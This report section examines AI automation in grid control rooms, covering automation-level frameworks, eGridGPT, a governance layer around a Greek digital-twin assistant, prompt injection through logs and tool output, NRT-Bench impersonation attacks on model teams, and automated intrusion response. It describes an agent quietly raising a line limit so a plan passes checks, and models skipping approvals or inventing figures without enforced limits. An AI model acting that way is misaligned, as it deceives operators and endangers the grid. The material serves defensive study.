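
The human factors paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the scale that most later work uses or disputes. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Contingency analysis, for instance, automates nearly all of the analysis and leaves the choice and the action to the operator.

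The scale for choosing and acting has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it calculates that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to anyone.

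Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They did not assume that a higher level of automation was better.

NERC sorts AI in real-time operations into three broader categories: decision support, co-pilot and active control. Decision support corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 4, co-pilot to level 5, and active control to level 7 and above. Level 6 is hard to place because the operator can veto an action, but the software acts if the operator does nothing.

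### One series of breaker commands at each level

Suppose an intruder's script uses an operator's workstation to open 30 breakers, one every 10 seconds. The defence is to block further commands from that workstation. Software recognises the pattern 25 seconds after the first command, when three breakers are open. Without software, people need five minutes from the first command to notice, consult one another and block the workstation. If the software warns them and suggests a response, they need three minutes from the warning, or 30 seconds if they only have to approve a prepared action. These times are invented, but other plausible times would rank these options in the same order.

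| Level | Who notices | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop the block | Breakers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no assistance | Operator | Operator and security team | Security team | Either team | 30 |
| 4: decision support | Software | Operator and security team | Security team | Either team | 21 |
| 5: co-pilot | Software | Operator, by approving | Software | Operator, by refusing | 6 |
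| 6: veto within 20 seconds | Software | Software, unless the operator objects | Software | Operator, for 20 seconds | 5 |
| 7: active control | Software | Software | Software | Nobody beforehand; the operator can reverse it | 3 |
| 10: active control | Software | Software | Software | Nobody, without a separate off switch | 3 |

Preparing the action in advance provides most of the benefit, reducing the number of open breakers from 21 to 6. Removing the person keeps only three more closed. If an attack sent all 30 commands in one second, every breaker would be open before the software recognised the pattern, whichever level of automation the utility had chosen. Only a check that holds each command before it reaches the breaker would help.

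Levels 5 and 6 differ when the operator is busy, though they look almost the same in the table. If the operator is on the phone and does not respond, level 5 lets the script open all 30 breakers, while level 6 stops it after five. If the commands are genuine, because the operator is disconnecting lines in the path of a wildfire, the operator at level 5 can carry on and ignore the software's request to block the workstation. At level 6 the operator has 20 seconds to notice the request and object, and at level 7 the software has already blocked the workstation.

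The choice of level therefore depends on how often the detector is wrong. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 1 per cent of alarms were real. Such a detector would be tiresome but tolerable at level 4. At level 7 it would block about 100 legitimate actions for every malicious one.

### Where AI is used and proposed

Most AI in grid operations today is at the advisory end. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning for forecasting and for recommendations to operators. SEA-IT is closer to level 5, because it offers to run a simulation or adjust power stations and then waits for approval. PNNL plans controls that reconfigure the grid on their own, which would be active control.

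CISA groups uses of AI by their layer in the Purdue model, a widely used way of dividing industrial networks. Sensors and other field devices are at level 0, local controllers such as RTUs at level 1, SCADA at level 2, site-wide support systems at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, predictive machine learning is used mainly at levels 0 to 3, where it might detect a failing machine or recommend maintenance. Language models are used mainly at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the operational network.

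A system's level does not determine how much it can do alone. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small trained models that help keep equipment in a safe state and may act directly on the grid, while a much more capable language model at level 4 may only write reports. The voluntary guidance therefore addresses autonomy separately. It advises limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and calls for a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

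Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, base the appropriate degree of automation on its possible consequences. They suggest that autonomous protection may need fallback and manual modes, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list six qualities that control-room staff expect of a new tool, including accuracy and the ability to take manual control when it malfunctions. Cassiadoro and colleagues consider repetitive tasks good candidates for at least partial automation, because bored operators make mistakes, but want continued monitoring where an error could do serious harm.

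### A-CPES and the choice of what to hand over

The most detailed scheme for AI agents is in *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for using them in energy systems. It concerns the work of dispatchers, the operators who plan and direct generation and switching. An agent accepts a goal, gathers information, formulates a problem and runs the software that solves it. It then carries out the solution, delegates parts of the work and records what happened. The framework offers five arrangements, which differ in where the agent's output takes effect without further human action.

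| Arrangement | Where the output takes effect | What people do | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nowhere | Read it | Any | Monitoring |
| Advisory | Dispatchers' plans | Approve every result | Hours to days | Scheduling maintenance outages |
| Approval | Grid models and working plans | Check at chosen stages | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling generation during the day |
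| Envelope | Physical equipment | Set limits and step in if the agent reaches them | Seconds to minutes | Controlling voltage or batteries |
| Negotiation | Agreements with outside companies | Audit afterwards | The payment cycle | Combining many small generators |

The choice of how much to automate depends on how much information the decision requires from different parts of the system, how hard a mistake would be to undo, and how much time people have to react. Zhang and colleagues exclude agents from protection and the fastest frequency control, which work in milliseconds to seconds and need predictable, testable behaviour.

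For the 30 breaker commands, these considerations conflict. Telling an attack from wildfire switching requires login records, work orders and power flows, which favours an agent that can gather them or a person who can judge them. But people have only seconds to act, which favours automatic action. Blocking one workstation is easy to undo if another is available, whereas disconnecting a whole control centre is not. A reasonable compromise would be to let software hold commands from one workstation for two minutes and leave anything broader to people.

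The framework also has six levels of autonomy, from A0, where the utility does not use an agent, to A5, where the agent works under supervision. A utility should raise the level only on specified evidence. At A1 the agent may only read, and staff must be able to trace its sources and replay its work. By A4, where it acts within limits, the evidence must cover every step of a switching sequence, because a sequence can pass through a dangerous state and still end safely. Evidence for raising the level must come from rare conditions, since thousands of hours of normal operation show little about how the agent would perform in a storm. The utility should test the agent again whenever its memory or tools change. At A4 and A5 it should also hold regular drills in which it withdraws the agent and measures whether staff can take over in time.

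Zhang and colleagues argue that a utility must adopt all of the agent's functions together, because each is of little use without the others. This contradicts Parasuraman and colleagues, who let designers automate one function and leave the next to people. Existing practice favours the older view, since contingency analysis has been useful for decades without carrying out any actions. *A-CPES* reports no experiments, and the few prototypes it cites run only on simulators.

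The framework is also hard to reconcile with the government guidance. CISA prefers to send data out of the operational network so that an AI system needs no lasting access to that network. An agent that gathers whatever information it needs would tend to cross the network's boundary. Zhang and colleagues list this among eight failures they predict, and they note that the temptation to cross is greatest where crossing is most useful.

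### How advice becomes control

A system's level of automation can rise without any change to the system itself. Suppose a utility buys a detector that lists suspicious workstations for its security team to investigate. The team agrees with nearly every entry, so the utility later sets the firewall between the control centre and the substations to read the list every minute and block every workstation on it. The detector's documents still describe it as advisory. One night, an operator switching lines ahead of a wildfire opens six breakers in a few minutes. The detector lists the operator's workstation, the firewall blocks it, and the operator can no longer command the substations from there. The detector still only produces a list, but the detector and firewall together operate at level 7 or higher.

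A utility can tell whether an output is advice or active control by tracing it to the equipment and finding out what happens if nobody responds. If nothing happens, the output is advice. If a firewall, dispatch program or timer acts on it, the utility should test and approve the two together as active control.

Time pressure can also mean that an agent in effect makes the decisions, even when a person still formally approves everything. Zhang and colleagues consider a grid that revises its generation plan every 15 minutes. If an agent only advises, a dispatcher has to understand each plan and act on it before the next arrives. When there is too little time, the dispatcher either falls behind or approves plans without examining them.

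An agent can also make the important decision before a person sees the plan. Suppose demand requires 420 megawatts on a line with a limit of 400, so the dispatch software finds no solution. An agent that formulates the problem for the software raises the limit to 430 and runs it again. The new plan loads the line to 98 per cent of the altered limit and passes every check that uses the same figure. The dispatcher approves the plan because it looks normal, but it loads the line to 105 per cent of its real limit. Zhang and colleagues propose applying a separate safety check to the problem instead of the resulting action, because the agent oversteps its authority when it formulates the problem. Here, a program outside the agent's control would compare the 430 megawatts with the authorised 400 and reject the change before the dispatch software ran.

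## Language-model assistants in the control room

An operator using a language-model assistant types a question in ordinary words, and the assistant returns text, figures or a suggested action. This can save time because the answer is often already in a manual or simulation program that the operator would otherwise have to open and search. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reliability standards for North America alone filled 1,926 pages in 2023. Regional and company manuals bring the total to several thousand.

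### From a question to an answer

Suppose one of the three lines between Seattle and Renton is out of service, and an operator asks a language model what would happen if another failed at 18:00 and which procedure would apply. The model's training ended months earlier and did not include the present state of this grid, so the software around the model has to supply the facts it needs to answer.

It finds the procedure by retrieval. Beforehand, a program divides the utility's manuals into short passages and converts each into an embedding, as Sandia's C2E2 does with its descriptions of the grid. It converts the question in the same way and scores every passage by

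similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage. A score near 1 usually means that the two texts deal with the same subject. The program copies the best-scoring passages into the model's input, and the model can then quote and cite them. The score does not show whether a procedure is still in force. If last year's version is still in the index, it will score about as well as this year's.

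The assistant calls a tool to find the overload. The model writes a short structured request that gives the name of a program (contingency analysis) and its arguments (the line and the hour). Ordinary software reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. In the earlier example, the result is that the surviving line would carry 134.8 per cent of its limit. The model then requests another tool or writes the answer.

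Each step can go wrong. The model might request 17:00 instead of 18:00, copy 134.8 as 143.8, or describe a dangerous overload as "some stress on the line". The simulation is as reliable as before, but the operator now depends on the model to enter the right inputs and report the results accurately.

### GridOptions, a tool without a chat window

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, uses an AI tool called GridOptions that works quite differently. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment, hours or a day ahead. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room.

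The three-bus triangle from the section on false measurements shows how switching can help. Suppose 90 megawatts flow from bus 1 to bus 3. The direct line carries 60, and the route through bus 2, which has twice the reactance, carries 30. If line 1–2 has a limit of 25 megawatts, it is overloaded. Opening it sends all 90 megawatts down the direct line, which is safe if that line can carry 100. Switching costs nothing, but a fault on the direct line would then cut bus 3 off from bus 1. Alternatively, the operator could pay a power station at bus 3 to produce 15 megawatts more, which would bring line 1–2 down to its limit and keep both routes open.

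Real grids offer far too many such choices for anyone to examine. A substation where each of eight connections can go to either of two busbars has 128 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have more than 10²¹. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues say that operators leave much of the grid's free flexibility unused because there are so many combinations. Computers can find options that people miss. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a 2016 study of the PJM network in which computed switching actions did better than those drawn from operators' knowledge and earlier studies.

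GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation to find good plans of several different kinds, then shows the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes better use of operators' expertise than a recommendation they can only accept or reject, and discourages them from trusting the software too much or too little. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple switching strategies could reduce congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* notes that such tools only assist operators, who still make the final choice.

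The tool cannot find a procedure or explain an alarm. However, it works from forecasts and a grid model rather than text, so it cannot misinterpret a sentence, and its users have hours to examine a plan.

### How eGridGPT works

eGridGPT, the NREL project that includes the alarm tool SEA-IT, aims to help with a much wider range of decisions. Choi and colleagues presented it in May 2024 as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in the control room. In their design, the operator's question reaches the model together with live data from SCADA, state estimation and contingency analysis. The model drafts suggestions, which the operator does not yet see. A digital twin, a computer model of the grid fed with operational data, simulates each one, and only the workable ones go forward.

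The operator can then add a complication, such as the failure of a communication link, and the twin runs the simulations again. Another filter removes suggestions that could cause a major outage. The operator sees the remaining suggestions and makes the final decision. Choi and colleagues leave that decision to the operator because eGridGPT cannot carry out its suggestions and is not legally accountable for them.

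*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the assistant would coordinate several programs. If an operator asks whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance, the assistant writes a Python program that collects the files and runs the stability software. If the result shows a cascade, it writes another program to look for a safer pattern of generation or switching. Writing programs as they are needed makes the assistant flexible, but new code can contain new mistakes.

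NREL already had a suitable simulator, built on a commercial energy management system. Its 2019 model of the western grid contains 8,387 substations and 15,973 buses. Developers would train the assistant first on general power engineering, then on standards and operating procedures, and finally on one utility's records. They would also test it on the certification exam that human operators take.

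The only experiment in the May 2024 report tested a clerical task, matching equipment names between the real-time model of a grid and the model that planners use. The two often name the same equipment differently, and matching the names by hand takes weeks. A small language model, Mistral 7B, did it within a minute. Choi and colleagues used the matches to update a planning model, then simulated one event on both grid models and got very similar power flows and frequencies. This is good evidence that the matching worked, but it does not show how well eGridGPT would advise an operator during an emergency.

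### How far deployment has gone

*AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, April 2025) still described eGridGPT's connection to control-room applications as a proof of concept and reported interest from utilities. In December 2025, Kroposki listed fully automated coordination between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step. Neither presentation, nor the one Choi gave in June 2026, names a utility whose operators use eGridGPT on a live grid.

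Another alarm assistant, aLLarMa, is easier to try because EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, has put a demonstration online and utilities can install the assistant on their own servers. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, and EPRI states that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". Separation can protect the data, but the model may still misinterpret a question or explain a correct result badly.

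Language models have gone further in planning work. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported a pilot begun that year by the supplier OATI and California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the American West. Khuhro, an OATI executive, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a summary of a 2026 conference panel, that the system is now in production. Power stations and line owners send California ISO more than 700 new outage requests a day. Each night, AI agents check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources.

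Human reviewers make the final decisions, and they work before the outages begin. Reviewing tomorrow's maintenance leaves much more time to catch a mistake than managing a disturbance does, though Khuhro calls this a live control room. Khuhro reports speed and volume but no error rate. OATI runs the system in its own data centres, which it says comply with NERC's security rules, so not all such models run on the utility's own premises.

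### An assistant for a model of the Greek grid

A much fuller test appeared in September 2026. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The twin has 35 buses and 46 lines, and it uses public data from the Greek operator and a European data platform to calculate steady-state conditions for a chosen hour. The assistant is not connected to the controls of the real grid.

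The language model can only request a tool or give a final answer. Ordinary software, which the researchers call the governance layer, treats both kinds of output as data and never runs them as code. It enforces four rules.

The layer permits only nine tools, for tasks such as retrieving measurements, reading notifications, describing the network, and starting a simulation or forecast. It also checks their arguments, so a request with an impossible date never reaches the twin.

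A request may take at most five steps. This prevents the model from calling tools indefinitely.

Three of the nine tools have side effects, and an operator must approve each use of them. One simulates a line outage and the other two start forecasts. The operator approves through a prompt on the dashboard; typing "yes" in the chat is not enough. Each approval is valid once, for one user, tool and set of arguments, and expires after five minutes.

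Every number in an answer must come from a calculation. For example, if an operator asks for yesterday's peak demand, the retrieval tool might return 7,210 megawatts at 14:00. The layer stores this value with its unit, time and source under a label such as F1. The model writes a sentence containing F1, and the layer replaces the label with the stored value. If the model writes a figure of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead. In the main test, the layer withheld 4 of 331 answers for this reason.

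The test had 118 tasks. Some were routine, and others involved malformed requests, missing data or failed services. Fourteen were adversarial and covered 12 families of attack, including hostile instructions, false claims of authority, reused approvals, corrupted measurements and attempts to exhaust the step limit. The researchers generated the tasks from templates, which limited their variety. Only 87 had distinct wording, and all 12 multi-step tasks used the same two tools.

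Mylonas and colleagues ran the whole set five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small model they hosted themselves. Over 590 runs, the assistant succeeded at 93.7 per cent of tasks. It chose the right tool with the right arguments in 96.5 per cent of the 310 runs where the researchers scored this. No run broke any of the four rules. The model requested forbidden tools 15 times, but the layer blocked every request.

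The researchers then ran the set three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Success ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent, and again no run broke a rule. Not every run tested every rule, because 180 needed approval and 796 ended in an answer. The researchers add that repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation.

To find out what each part contributed, they tested the model without the layer, then the layer without the model. In the second test, a simple rule-based program matched each question to a tool. The table covers three repetitions of the 118 tasks, and "routine" means the 62 tasks that asked for ordinary information or analysis.

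| | Complete system | Model without the layer | Layer without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needing approval that went ahead without it | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Answers with support for every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Correct tool in routine runs | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Routine runs completed successfully | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, the model chose tools almost as well, but all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval. The model also answered with invented values in all 30 runs where the data were missing. Smaller experiments removed one safeguard at a time. With only the approval gate removed, all 45 runs again went ahead, and with only the check on arguments removed, half of the malformed requests got through. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while a typical answer took about two seconds.

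The simple program in the last column failed all 12 tasks with several steps because it could choose only one tool. It handled 48 of the other 50 routine tasks correctly (96 per cent), about as well as the language model. However, the test questions came from templates, which suit fixed rules, and operators under pressure would phrase theirs in many more ways. Before deciding whether it needs a language model, a utility could test both systems on real questions from its control room.

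### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's rules, the operator's question, retrieved documents and tool results as one stream of text. Training teaches it to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably identify which parts of the text it should take them from. In prompt injection, an attacker adds text that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can put this text in the question itself (direct injection) or in material that the assistant reads while answering (indirect injection).

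Control rooms hold a lot of text that an assistant might read, including alarm comments, equipment descriptions, work orders, suppliers' bulletins and messages from other companies. Some of this text comes from strangers. For example, many systems record the user name typed in a failed login, so an outsider can write text into a log without a password. If an assistant later summarises that log, the outsider's text becomes part of its input.

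False data injection changes measurements and could mislead GridOptions or any other program that uses them, whereas prompt injection needs a model that follows instructions written in text. The possible harm from prompt injection depends on what the assistant can do. If it can operate equipment, hostile text might trigger a command. If it only writes summaries, the text might still make it leave out an alarm or describe an intrusion as routine maintenance.

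Mylonas and colleagues tested indirect injection by putting hostile text in the equipment descriptions that one tool returned. They confirmed that the text reached the model, and no forbidden action followed. But only one of the 118 tasks used this route, so the result is weak evidence about the many other ways to word or place such text. In the main test, 6 of the 70 adversarial runs failed at their task. The model refused or went off topic in five of them and produced unreadable output in the other. An attacker might therefore be able to deprive operators of the assistant just when they need it, without getting any command past the layer.

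### NRT-Bench and the simulated nuclear plant

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who keep sending misleading messages to language models in charge of a plant. Five copies of one model form the team in a simulated nuclear control room. The senior operator has final authority, and the other four are the reactor operator, turbine operator, field operator and safety adviser.

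A simple text-based simulator tracks six critical safety functions. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds harmful. Fixed rules classify each action by its possible impact. Minor actions take effect at once, while major ones need approval from a program that stands in for a human supervisor.

The messages come through four channels, which represent an outsider, someone impersonating an insider, a compromised supplier and a compromised AI assistant. The attacker, also a language model, can send up to ten messages in a session and gets some feedback on the effect of each before writing the next. Researchers can switch on the safety adviser and ten other guardrails, such as a check on the sender's signature or a rule that two team members must agree.

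In the first experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each team. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of sessions when GPT-5.4-mini ran it and in 37.5 per cent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy against both. The table shows how the defences affected the results when the plant started in a normal state. Each figure is based on 72 sessions.

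| Defences switched on | GPT-5.4-mini: safety function lost | Claude Haiku 4.5: safety function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Safety adviser | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Ten guardrails | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

With both defences, GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function only once in 72 sessions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost one 31 times. Each team's safety adviser was a copy of the same model, and the Claude copy approved many requests from supposed authorities that the GPT copy vetoed. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the guardrails work best on clearly structured requests, while the Claude team more often wrote ordinary prose.

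The researchers conclude that a defence can protect one model and make another more vulnerable. The evidence for the protection is stronger. Adding the adviser to the guardrails reduced GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 sessions to 1, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 24 to 31, could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call for repeated trials. Even so, a utility cannot assume that a defence tested with one model will work with another.

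In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, the two models from the first experiment, and against Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. These rates were lower than in the first experiment, probably in part because recorded messages cannot adapt to a new team's replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than GPT-5.4-mini (8.7 against 11.4 per cent), reversing their order in the first experiment.

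Fifty of the 149 attacks succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. A panel that required all four models to approve every action might therefore have stopped every attack in the set. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, since a real attacker could adapt to the panel. A panel would also be slower and would probably reject more legitimate actions, which could be dangerous when a grid needs switching within minutes.

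### What carries over to grids

The percentages from NRT-Bench do not predict how often an attack on a grid would succeed. The simulator does not realistically model a reactor, let alone a power grid, and its operators have far more authority than the Greek assistant or eGridGPT. A grid also has protection relays that act without input from any language model.

The channels of attack apply better to control rooms. Grid operators regularly receive requests from maintenance crews, suppliers, power stations and neighbouring control rooms, and good operation depends on taking them seriously. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's neighbours had correct information when its own screens were wrong. An assistant that ignored every outside message would be safe from many attacks but could dismiss a genuine warning. It would be better to verify the sender by another route, such as calling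 back on a known number, before the message affects a recommendation.

The four models in NRT-Bench are fairly small, as are those in the Greek experiment. Utilities that keep data on their own computers tend to need small models. A larger model might resist these attacks better, but a utility would have to test it with its own tools and messages to know.

### Limits enforced outside the model

One response to these dangers is to put firm limits around the model instead of relying on its judgement. The Greek experiment strongly supports this. A program that checks a tool's name against a list of nine will reject a forbidden tool however persuasive the hostile text is. The check takes milliseconds and works the same way with any model the utility uses.

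Such a limit needs a rule that a program can check, and no simple rule defines good advice. In the main test, the Greek assistant made 11 wrong choices of data or arguments without breaking any rule. It used the wrong source five times, such as the solar forecast for a question about wind. It also chose the wrong hour three times and the wrong date twice, and once returned the wrong number of notifications. Every figure came from a proper calculation, but for a different question. An operator who asks about 19:00 and receives the result for 18:00 could miss an overload that begins in between.

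An approval gate has the same weakness. In three runs, the operator's request was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. Suppose all three Seattle–Renton lines are in service, each at 47 per cent of its limit. Losing one would put the other two at about 70 per cent, while losing two would put the last at about 140 per cent. An operator who approved the one-line simulation would receive a correct and reassuring result for the wrong case. A test program gave the approvals in the experiment, so the results could not show whether a person would notice the error.

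A calculated number may also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. To recreate a past hour, the Greek twin divides the country's total demand equally among its 20 loads. If demand is 6,000 megawatts, each load gets 300, whether it represents a large city or a rural area. The layer can prove that a line flow came from this simulation, but not that the real line carried that much. It would not detect false measurements either.

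The model still writes the text around the numbers, so it could report an overload accurately but add that no action is needed, or leave out the one alarm that matters. NRT-Bench also shows that harm can occur within fixed limits, since its simulated plant lost safety functions even though action classification and an approval step were active in every session. A program that only blocks actions cannot prevent harm caused by a failure to act.

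Designers can reduce these errors further. eGridGPT's planned simulations could reject a suggestion that would overload a line, but would not detect when the assistant had answered the wrong question. GridOptions gives the operator more to compare by showing several options with the evidence for and against each. The Greek assistant already displays the source and time of every value, and Mylonas and colleagues plan to make it ask for clarification when two sources are easy to confuse. Their next study will put operators in a simulated control room, with and without the assistant, and measure whether the operators catch answers drawn from the wrong source.

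## Automated response to an intrusion

In an automated response, software detects an intrusion and takes the defensive action itself. If an assistant only gives advice, the intruder stays in the network until somebody acts. Automated actions range from ending one remote session to separating part of the grid from the rest, and the severe ones can cause the outage that the attacker wanted.

### From ending a session to splitting the grid

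| Response | Benefit | Side effects | How easily staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a remote session | Removes an intruder who is using a stolen password, at least until the next login | May interrupt an engineer in the middle of a repair | Within a minute, by logging in again |
| Isolate a computer | Stops malware from spreading or contacting the attacker | Removes the service the computer provided, and may set off destructive malware | Within minutes, unless malware has erased the machine |
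| Block commands to substations | Stops an intruder from opening breakers remotely | Stops the operators from switching too | Within seconds, though an overload may have developed meanwhile |
| Switch substations to local control | Makes the equipment ignore all remote commands | Needs crews on site and slows all switching | Over hours, because a crew has to visit each site |
| Separate part of the grid | Keeps a disturbance from spreading | May black out the separated part | Over minutes to hours, after operators match frequency and voltage on both sides |

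Software can end sessions, isolate computers and block commands without human help, but switching a substation to local control usually requires someone to turn a selector switch on site. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* therefore advises operators to practise running their equipment manually, which is how Ukrainian crews ran theirs in 2015.

Separating part of the grid is the riskiest response, because the separated part must immediately balance its own supply and demand. If it is short of power, its frequency falls and relays may disconnect customers within seconds. *Smart Grid Security* (2016) describes splitting the grid as giving up some quality of service to reduce the risk of a complete collapse.

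Engineers use "islanding" both for separating part of a power grid so that it runs on its own and for cutting a control network's outside connections while power continues to flow normally. In May 2023, attackers breached 22 Danish energy companies, and several went into "island" operation without customers noticing. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* says these companies disconnected from the main electric grid. According to the Danish outlet DK Havenergi, they disconnected their IT systems and ran their plants by hand, which is the more likely meaning for an attack on firewalls.

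Isolating even one computer can backfire, because some malware erases files or disables equipment when it loses contact with the attacker. FERC and NERC's *Cyber Planning for Response and Recovery Study* (2020), based on interviews with eight utilities, warns that containment is not always the best option. If an intruder has been inside for a long time, a security team may prefer to watch first and find every foothold before removing any. According to Utility Dive, Tony Turner, an executive at the security company Fortress, objected that such malware is uncommon and that waiting gives attackers more time. Good backups make the choice easier. Some of the eight utilities run their servers as virtual machines, which exist only as software, so staff can save a copy as evidence and restore a clean version in minutes.

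A utility can also isolate its control network in stages. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), included a plan for a fictitious transmission company in guidance it developed with international partners and published that July. The company first blocks access to its operational technology (OT) network for staff at home, then for staff in the office. Next it cuts all links between OT and other systems, then the less important links to other companies' control networks. Finally it isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each step.

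Complete isolation forces staff to do by hand what linked computers normally do, and it can reveal forgotten dependencies, such as a control network that gets its clock signal or checks its passwords through the office network. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss these dependencies. Isolated computers also stop receiving patches, and staff who bring in files on memory sticks may also bring in malware. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, the American agency wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks to months.

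### How sure the defender has to be

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. C is the cost of responding when there is no attack, and L is the loss from failing to respond when there is one, in the same units. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Responding is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C < p × L, or p > C / (C + L).

Suppose failing to act against a real intrusion does 20 units of harm, and isolating an operator's workstation by mistake does 1. The defender should isolate the workstation when the probability that the intrusion is real is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If ending a remote session by mistake does 0.05 units of harm, the defender should end the session when that probability is above 0.05/20.05, or about 0.25 per cent.

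In the earlier base-rate example, only about 1 per cent of alarms were real. If the software isolated a workstation after each of 100 alarms, the 99 mistakes would cause 99 units of harm and the one correct response would prevent 20. Ending a session each time would cause about 5 units of harm and prevent the same 20. The alarm therefore justifies ending a session but not isolating a workstation. At this rate of real alarms, a response that prevents 20 units of harm when correct is worthwhile only if it causes less than about 0.2 units when mistaken.

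This calculation assumes that a correct response costs nothing and prevents the whole loss. In reality, isolating a workstation disrupts work during a real attack too, and the intruder may have another way in. If the response costs C either way and prevents only a share s of the loss, it is worthwhile when

p > C / (s × L).

An isolation that prevents half the loss therefore needs 10 per cent confidence.

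Sometimes it is better to look for more evidence before responding. In the earlier example of an unexplained breaker opening, the probability of an attack was 0.1 per cent, too low to justify even ending a session. An unfamiliar login raised it to about 15 per cent, enough to justify isolating the workstation. Software can search the login records in less than a second.

C and L also change from hour to hour. Operators can spare a workstation on a quiet night but perhaps not during a storm. Opening a lightly loaded line does little harm, while opening one of two heavily loaded lines may start a cascade. A detector can estimate p, but estimating L requires contingency analysis. Repeated small harms can also amount to more than their sum. By this arithmetic, 1,000 mistakenly ended sessions a day would total 50 units, but engineers who kept losing their connections might be unable to maintain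 the grid at all.

### Learning to defend by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose responses without anyone calculating a threshold for each situation. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe how it works. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of computers that show signs of compromise. It chooses an action, such as scanning or restoring one of them, and then receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. Over many simulated attacks, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected value of

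G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

One typical reward scheme gives the agent −2 for a compromised computer, −1 for restoring a computer and +0.1 for doing nothing. If the first penalty applies at every step, a computer that stays compromised for ten steps loses the agent 20 points, while restoring it loses 1. Ignoring the discount on later rewards and the small bonus for doing nothing, the agent should learn to restore a computer when it is more than about 5 per cent likely to be compromised. Whoever sets the rewards therefore determines how readily the agent acts, perhaps without realising it.

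Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that detailed reward schemes can produce worse and riskier defenders. In one of their two simulators, the agents that performed best on average were trained with a simple scheme: +1 when no computer was compromised, −1 when all were, and 0 otherwise. These agents used costly actions sparingly even though the scheme did not penalise those actions. Bates and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual scoring. If an attacker who holds two computers takes a third and the defender restores it within the same step, the simulator records only two compromised computers.

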